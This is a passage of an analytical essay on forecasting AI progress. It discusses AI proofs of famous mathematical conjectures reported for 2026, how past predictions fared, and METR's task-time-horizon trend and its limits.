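In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 24, 2026), Patel says that models are still less productive at work because they lack some learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He also says that a key difference between people and current AI is how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game. Astra's results are evidence against that for small puzzle games, but not for the long, open-ended games that people usually play.

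Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030. He once gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job like a human by 2032. He now thinks AI that is good at AI research will help supply this ability, not that the ability is unnecessary.

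## What did AI's mathematical results of 2026 show?

Famous open problems are a good test of whether AI can think deeply or have new ideas, because many experts have failed to solve them and there is no published solution to memorize. Programs can also check the proofs, which settles most arguments about whether an answer is right.

In 2025 AI's results were still modest. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), a team that included Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23, matched them on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in one evening. In *Open No More* (2026), the complexity theorist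 Lance Fortnow points out that AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, which implies that OpenAI gave it more than 3,700.

### Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even though viscosity, its internal friction, tends to smooth the motion.

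OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that a smooth outside force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, their work would total 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

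The agents found the proof, but OpenAI's staff decided which problem looked most promising and when to pool the results. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents, including two versions with an outside force. They also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about the frictionless Euler equations, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used another AI tool to collect the best insights from each group and share them with the rest.

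### Where the Navier–Stokes ideas came from

The general strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the outside force out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether the fluid blows up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realized that the force might help them construct a blowup. They build a solution from an endless series of finer and finer layers of motion. The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that the broad motion amplifies each fine layer exponentially until the fine layer dominates, while the fine layers barely affect the broad ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the layers added up to a blowup, but the force they required was not smooth, and Clay's version of the problem requires a smooth force.

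Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already working on that step with several AI models, including OpenAI's. By August 22 they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI started its own effort on September 1, after hearing rumors that Millennium problems had been solved. It later traced the rumors to Alpöge and Buckmaster.

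Buckmaster's public statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from this unpublished work. OpenAI denies that any of its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, and says the two sides' proofs differ significantly. The company cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

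The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves for originality. On OpenAI's account, the agents took a published strategy and found the step its inventors were missing. If the model had also learned from the unpublished drafts, it started with more of the solution. It would still have had to add something, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Millennium problem, although they believed they had a proof for a somewhat easier version. In either case, the rumor helped by giving OpenAI reason to think such problems might now be solvable.

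In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved, with heavy use of AI, that the fluid can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the approaches experts expected, which is to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact solution exists close to it.

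### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate for the primes below n never grows much faster than the square root of n. Riemann stated it as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero.

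Claude tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, but it made progress on a related question, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. Mathematicians had long ago proved that at least a certain share of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised that minimum. That week, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

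Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, after about six weeks of work with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives its length as 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language, in 175,187 files. Others soon cut it to 300,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes who did what. The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and found the right setting to try them in. This led the pair to imitate multiplicity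 with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge wrote that Claude was far ahead near the end. He works for the company that sells Claude, so his account may be biased, but it credits each of them with particular steps.

Experts have not yet agreed on how new the method is. Tao reports that, on very early analysis, the proof appears to use the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with other fields. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes two Oxford mathematicians. Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas people had already toyed with, but the November proof seems to have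 "completely different ingredients". James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the November proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique.

### VP ≠ VNP and matrix multiplication

The determinant of a 2 × 2 grid of numbers, with a and b above c and d, is ad − bc. The permanent is the same with a plus sign, ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 grid, both are sums of more than six billion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in under a thousand multiplications, but nobody has found a comparable one for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there isn't one. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ.

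Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on November 23. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that in Anthropic's version the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, this equals n² when n is 256 and n³ when n is about 134 million, and it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true cost may be far higher than the proof shows.

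An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the two companies' methods look similar. Both use a highly nontrivial form of compression and finish with diagonalization, the trick Cantor used to show that no list contains every real number. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, an ambitious program that researchers had built to attack the question. AI found a new way to make an old trick work, without a theory that people had thought might be needed.

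The result on matrix multiplication answers a question open since 1969. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. In October OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by only 4.8. In November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent, although many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. It infers that AI is creating general tools as well as solving single problems. Reuse across problems is a good sign of a real theory, but mathematicians have long studied the geometry of tensors, so the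 strength of that inference depends on how much of the framework is new.

### Scoring the predictions

Most people who made checkable predictions underestimated AI. The Week's *Proof* reports that in 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called the Millennium problems "totally inaccessible to computers". In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow quotes his own 2022 article and admits he failed to imagine how soon models would find proofs themselves. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and thezvi report several forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis and the other Millennium problems.

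| Forecaster | Prediction | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connes | Computers cannot touch the Millennium problems | 2000 | Wrong |
| Fortnow | AI that can fill in and verify the proofs in Fortnow's papers is a long way off | 2022 | Wrong in under five years |
| Lunt | No important scientific breakthroughs through 2027, except by accident | 2025 | Wrong, if mathematics counts as science |
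| Ruthenis | Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | 2025 | Wrong for mathematics |
| Benson-Tilsen | AI probably won't create many concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians | 2025 | Open |
| Superforecasters | 10% chance that another Millennium problem is solved by the end of 2026 | 2026 | It happened |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | Riemann hypothesis resolved around 2035 | A week before the proof | About 9 years too late |
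| Tao | Riemann hypothesis proved "maybe 2050" | October 2026 | About 24 years too late |

Lunt's exception for accidents would cover Claude's result in August, which came out of a failed attempt at something else. It doesn't cover Navier–Stokes or VP ≠ VNP, where AI proved a conjecture or answered a question that people had stated decades earlier. Someone could still defend Lunt by crediting the people who steered the models. That defense is harder to make for another November result, a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Aaronson reports that the three researchers who published it say AI generated its main ideas entirely, with minimal intellectual help from people. They used GPT-6.2 Astra, and verified and simplified its argument themselves.

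Ruthenis was right to expect selective reporting, since OpenAI published its successes and not the thousands of problems its models failed to solve. But those failures don't make a proof of a famous conjecture any less valid. Ruthenis also warned that the whole forecast might be invalidated if AI solved mathematics. A success rate below 10% falls short of that, but it is much closer than Ruthenis expected.

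A single event cannot show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable. When an event given a 10% chance happens, the logarithmic penalty used to train language models is 2.3, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. The misses are stronger evidence together than individually, because experts, crowds and skeptics of AI all erred in the same direction. These results should lower confidence in Lunt's late date for a superhuman coder, because that date depends on language models being unable to find important insights. They affect Benson-Tilsen's forecast less, because it depends on whether AI can create concepts.

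### Solving problems and building theories

Instead of referring to deep thinking, many people now distinguish between solving problems that someone has already stated and building the theories that good problems come from. Before AI had solved any Millennium problem, Patel discussed this distinction in *Grant Sanderson* with Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. Sanderson described two ways someone might prove the Riemann hypothesis.

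One way was to connect existing fields. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula for the spacing of the zeta function's zeros, and Dyson recognized it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A model that knows both subjects should be able to notice such a connection without a chance conversation. The other way was to build a large new body of theory. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed two, the theories of elliptic curves and of modular forms, and both had to exist before anyone could ask the question that linked them. Sanderson thought that an AI able to build the right new theory would probably transform other work too, whereas one that only connected fields might not.

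The evidence is mixed on which of these AI can do. *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September, after the Navier–Stokes proof, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said AI was still not making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes a first reaction from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information so that a quick test can detect errors, but still suspected that a proof with a more natural code exists.

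An invented object of this kind is more than a recombination of published steps, so it counts against the claim that AI cannot come up with anything new. It is weaker evidence that AI can build theories, because mathematicians value a concept for what it explains and the further work it makes possible. It is too early to judge the code on either.

### Why cheap checking helps

Easy checking helps AI both in training and in use. In training, Lean can grade millions of attempts and almost never accepts a wrong proof. Nearly all attempts at a very hard problem are wrong, so a checker that accepted even 1% of wrong answers would mostly reward mistakes, as with the judge of ideas in the earlier example.

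When a model is in use, checking makes a large search worthwhile. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. But without a checker, nobody knows which attempt to keep.

Checking each step also makes long arguments possible. If a proof has 500 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of no errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If Lean checks every step and the model redoes the ones that fail, it needs only about 505 tries. The model still has to find steps that help prove the theorem, because Lean checks only whether each step is valid.

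No such checker exists for theories. Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois both worked on whether a general formula could solve fifth-degree equations, as one does for quadratic equations. Abel proved first that no such formula exists. Galois's approach led to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which later became important in physics and cryptography. A program that graded only whether the question had been answered would give both the same score. Experts of the time did no better. They rejected Galois's papers, and mathematicians took about a century to agree on the value of his approach.

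In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview, Patel draws similar examples from astronomy. Copernicus's theory that the planets circle the Sun at first made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's, which put the Earth at the center, so a grader that rewarded accuracy would have rejected it. By contrast, Johann Bode's rule for the spacing of the planets fitted the six known planets, and then Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, but Neptune didn't fit, which showed that the match had been a fluke. Tao said that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so the bottleneck is now evaluating them. Because an idea's value depends partly on what happens later and on what other people adopt, he thinks reinforcement learning may never work for evaluating ideas as it does for narrower problems.

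Developers might find partial substitutes. For example, they could reward a model for definitions that shorten the proofs of many known theorems, which a program can measure. This reward would favor concepts that organize existing mathematics, but could miss concepts whose uses nobody has discovered yet.

### Were these distinctions drawn after the fact?

Patel admitted to Sanderson that he was raising his standard for AI. Two or three years earlier, he had asked why models with so much knowledge never connected ideas to make a discovery. Once they began to do so, he asked instead for interesting new problems and concepts.

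The distinction between checkable and uncheckable tasks is less open to this suspicion. Ruthenis and Demski both used it in 2025, before the main results, and it follows from how developers train models. It also implied, correctly, that formal subjects would advance first. But the boundary is a matter of degree. Some of OpenAI's October proofs had no Lean version, and if they are correct, models can also find long arguments that no program has checked.

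The distinction between solving problems and building theories also came before the Riemann proof, but it is harder to use in a forecast. Understanding AI quotes Tao's view, from March, that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Many researchers had assumed a proof would take new theories. If they now conclude that existing tools were enough, they may be right, but people could explain away any future result in the same way. A fairer test would be for mathematicians to say in advance which open problems need new theory, and then see whether AI solves those less often.

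P versus NP already offers one such test. Fortnow wrote in November that solving it requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. After the Riemann proof, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect a solution by AI soon. But prediction markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, according to thezvi. If AI soon settles the question by a method that experts recognize as new theory, the distinction will no longer be a reason to expect late dates.

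### Evidence from outside mathematics

AI's other most striking advances have been in theoretical computer science, which is also deductive. Defector argues that AI will have more trouble the more a field depends on experiments, and reports mixed results in physics. For instance, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weak evidence of a limit, since physicists have not found such a theory either, and the Navier–Stokes agents used over 300 times as many tokens, about 130 billion.

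Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Patel's complaint that GPT-6 cannot be his video editor is consistent with this. But video edits are harder to check than mathematics, and an editor also has to remember what worked last month. The example therefore doesn't show whether the model needs better feedback or a better memory.

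## Do overall trends forecast better than claims about a missing ability?

People have been naming abilities that AI lacks for as long as AI has existed, and AI has since acquired many of them. One reply to Lunt was that every gain so far was in something earlier systems could not do, so anyone who names a new barrier has to show how it differs from those AI has already overcome. Otherwise, the better forecast is that AI will keep improving at the measured rate.

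The first premise is true by definition, because a gain is something earlier systems could not do. The objection therefore depends on how many predicted barriers fell, how many still stand, and how long the fallen ones lasted, since a barrier that takes 50 years to fall is a good reason to forecast a late date.

Lunt distinguishes deep thinking from past barriers by arguing that all the recent gains were in shallow thinking. Lunt also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would stay on task much longer without supervision, especially on simple, well-specified tasks, and would beat many video games it had never played. Longer tasks and better game scores therefore don't count against Lunt's view, but AI's 2026 results in mathematics do.

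### Three older forecasts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas, first in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, and then in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Word-by-word translation with a dictionary | Computers can do it | Correct |
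| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe; proofs that follow a mechanical procedure | Computers can do it | Correct |
| Complex formal | Chess and Go; proofs with no mechanical procedure | Computers can do part of it | Computers beat the best players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016, and AI has proved famous conjectures |
| Nonformal | Riddles; translation that depends on context; problems that need insight | Computers cannot do it | Language models do much of it |

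Dreyfus did better than this table suggests. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Dreyfus was closer to the truth, and he was right about most nonformal activities for the rest of the century. He also got the order of progress roughly right, since machines could play tic-tac-toe well long before chess, and chess long before they could produce good translations.

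Dreyfus mistook a limit of one method for a limit of computers. He argued that nobody could reduce skills like translation to explicit rules, and nobody has. But computers gained these skills when developers trained neural networks on examples, which is close to how Dreyfus thought people acquire them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals very good at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent and only seems hard because people are bad at it.

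This distinction has held up well for movement. AI reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems before a robot could reliably do housework. The distinction has held up less well for perception. By about 2015, software could sort photographs into categories as accurately as people, although models still miscount objects in pictures.

Moravec also extrapolated a trend. He estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would provide them by 2030. Graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 reached that speed around 2017, though their operations are not quite the kind he had in mind. Humanlike robots did not arrive with that computing power, so here the distinction between abilities was a better guide than the trend.

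In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne listed three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation (such as working with the fingers in a cramped space), creative intelligence, and social intelligence (such as negotiating or caring for someone). They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgments to estimate, from the bottlenecks, the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

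| Occupation | Probability that computers could take it over |
|---|---|
| Restaurant cooks | 96% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 94% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |

Thirteen years later, AI writes fluent prose and proves theorems, while people still cook and wait tables. The forecast's two decades are not over, and an occupation involves more than its best-known task, so the individual probabilities may still prove accurate. But the bottleneck for creativity has clearly weakened faster than the one for physical manipulation. The results for social intelligence are mixed, because a chatbot can negotiate by text but can't help a patient out of bed.

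In all three cases, the claims about what was hard for the methods of the day were mostly sound. But to turn those claims into forecasts, the forecasters also had to assume how long those methods would last, and they had little evidence about that. We can't use these cases to estimate how often such claims fail, because they are three of the best-known forecasts and not a random sample.

### How METR measures a time horizon

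The trend that forecasters cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
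2. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt them against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. An AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success at each task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%.

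The curve has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, α is higher for a more capable system, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, that factor is about 5, and a system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

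A 10-hour horizon means that the AI is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 10 hours. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The success rate is an average, and the AI's chances vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

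The horizons have grown enormously. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the figures up to February 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the latest one from METR's November update:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
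| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The recent numbers are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has since added longer tasks. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. In its January revision, METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

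The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always require the same improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using the data to determine how difficulty depends on task length. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's straight line did.

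This correction strengthens the evidence that the recent acceleration is real. Much of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell in the easy stretch, yet it took 21 months. The rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 was outside that stretch and took 14 months. Even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5 hours, is more than seven times o1's horizon.

### Extrapolating the trend

If a horizon H₀ doubles every d months, then after t months it is

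H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, according to Williams (2026) in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, and Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows by a factor of 10 in a year, compared with 3.3 at the seven-month rate.

The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and shows when the trend would reach longer tasks.

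| Length of task | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

Making the task ten times longer adds only one year to the forecast at the fast rate, or about two at the slow rate. So people who agree on the doubling time can give similar dates even if they disagree widely about how long a task AI must handle.

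In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra describes making such a calculation early in 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster trend was correct. Within weeks METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and by autumn the horizon was around 40. The faster trend would have given 50. Extrapolation beat most other methods here, but only for forecasters who chose the right period to extrapolate from.

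### How well have forecasters done?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, compares many people's forecasts with 18 months of results. He finds that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

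| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
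| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the scale of the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in late 2024) | September 2026 |

*AI 2027*, which many readers considered wildly aggressive, was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as its scenario. It even underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Williams adds that superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI achieved one in July 2025. By contrast, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 has held up well.

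Todd's worst miss was giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. The estimate was low partly because Todd expected there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insight. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. In this case, relying on a plausible distinction made the forecast less accurate than one based on a simple trend would have been.

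Todd also made the mistake of forecasting halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, because in early 2025 nobody could tell which would continue. That was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed. All these questions cover the same 18 months of rapid progress, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than there are rows. Correct optimistic forecasts from such a period are weaker evidence of skill than the same number spread over several decades.

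Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. This fits the pattern that people have been worst at forecasting AI's performance on tests and better at forecasting its real-world effects.

### Tidy tasks and real work

A trend covers only the kinds of tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and in *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges. A program scores every task, so none can call for value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with others, few require the AI to conserve a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

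That goes too far. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, so the rate of improvement is not limited to one set of programming exercises, though the horizons differed greatly between domains. But Witkin is right that the length of the horizons is misleading. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

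*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, measures the gap between benchmarks and real work using data that OpenAI and Google released on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

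Some of this gap arises because METR timed professionals who were new to each task. Someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by messiness and everything else.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the gap between the benchmark and real work is constant. If it stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by 18 months at the fast rate or three years at the slow one. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, forecasts based on the benchmark trend will be far too early.

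Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks changed during it. Researchers who come to trust a model may give it vaguer and harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement. OpenAI could check this by giving new models a sample of the jobs its staff assigned in June.

METR has started to test messier abilities too. Its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are first measurements, so nobody can yet say how fast AI is improving at either task. AI's progress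 on work that requires judgment will lag only briefly behind its progress on checkable work if scores rise as quickly as they did in programming, but the lag will be long if they barely move for two years while the main trend continues.

### Which trend to extend

Forecasters who extrapolate have to choose which trend to extend, and that choice depends on which abilities they think matter. Using METR's time-horizon trend to predict when AI research will be automated assumes that research depends mainly on the skills METR's tasks require. That assumption may be true, but it is a claim about kinds of thinking, and the trend can't support it.

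According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025), someone in 2013 could have predicted the next two years of speech recognition scores quite well from earlier scores, but those scores gave no hint that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. By 2018 models had overtaken people on a reading comprehension test, but they were still useless for most work.

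The time a task takes people is not always a good measure of its difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian cite research in which it poorly predicted whether AI would succeed, both at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically valuable tasks. In those areas a time horizon means little, even if it grows steadily. Benchmark scores correlate strongly, which is some reason to expect one trend to represent many others, but these correlations come mostly from tests with checkable answers.

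Even *AI 2027* relies on guesses about missing abilities once its trend runs out. Lunt examined how its team estimated the time from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be such a researcher, and a 25% chance that the missing skills would take two years of work at the human pace. Two other possibilities, at 30% each, would take five years, and one of these was that the gap is a scientific problem and not just an engineering one. The average is

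0.15 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 years,

which the team then shortened to allow for the help of the AI coders. Lunt objects that the percentages are intuition dressed up as mathematics. They are certainly intuition, as are Lunt's own dates. But because the team wrote them down, a reader who thinks the scientific gap is more likely, or would take 20 years, can change that one number and see what happens.

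### When trends bend

Processor clock speeds doubled every few years until about 2004, then almost stopped rising because faster chips overheated. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing for years afterward. As of 2003, extrapolating clock speed had worked as well as extrapolating transistor counts, but forecasts that extended the clock speed trend soon became very wrong.

A coming slowdown can be invisible in the data. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially at first and levels off at a ceiling, following the equation

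dx/dt = rx(1 − x/L),

where L is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. When x has reached 5% of the ceiling, it is still growing at 95% of the original rate, and no noisy measurement would detect the difference. METR considers such a curve a poor fit to its results because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and adds that small differences in the data can give wildly different ceilings.

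So far, the growth of time horizons has sped up. Some forecasters attributed this to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. They thought it would be brief, because companies could only keep expanding at that rate until reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing power. The post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that if the effect ended soon, it would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

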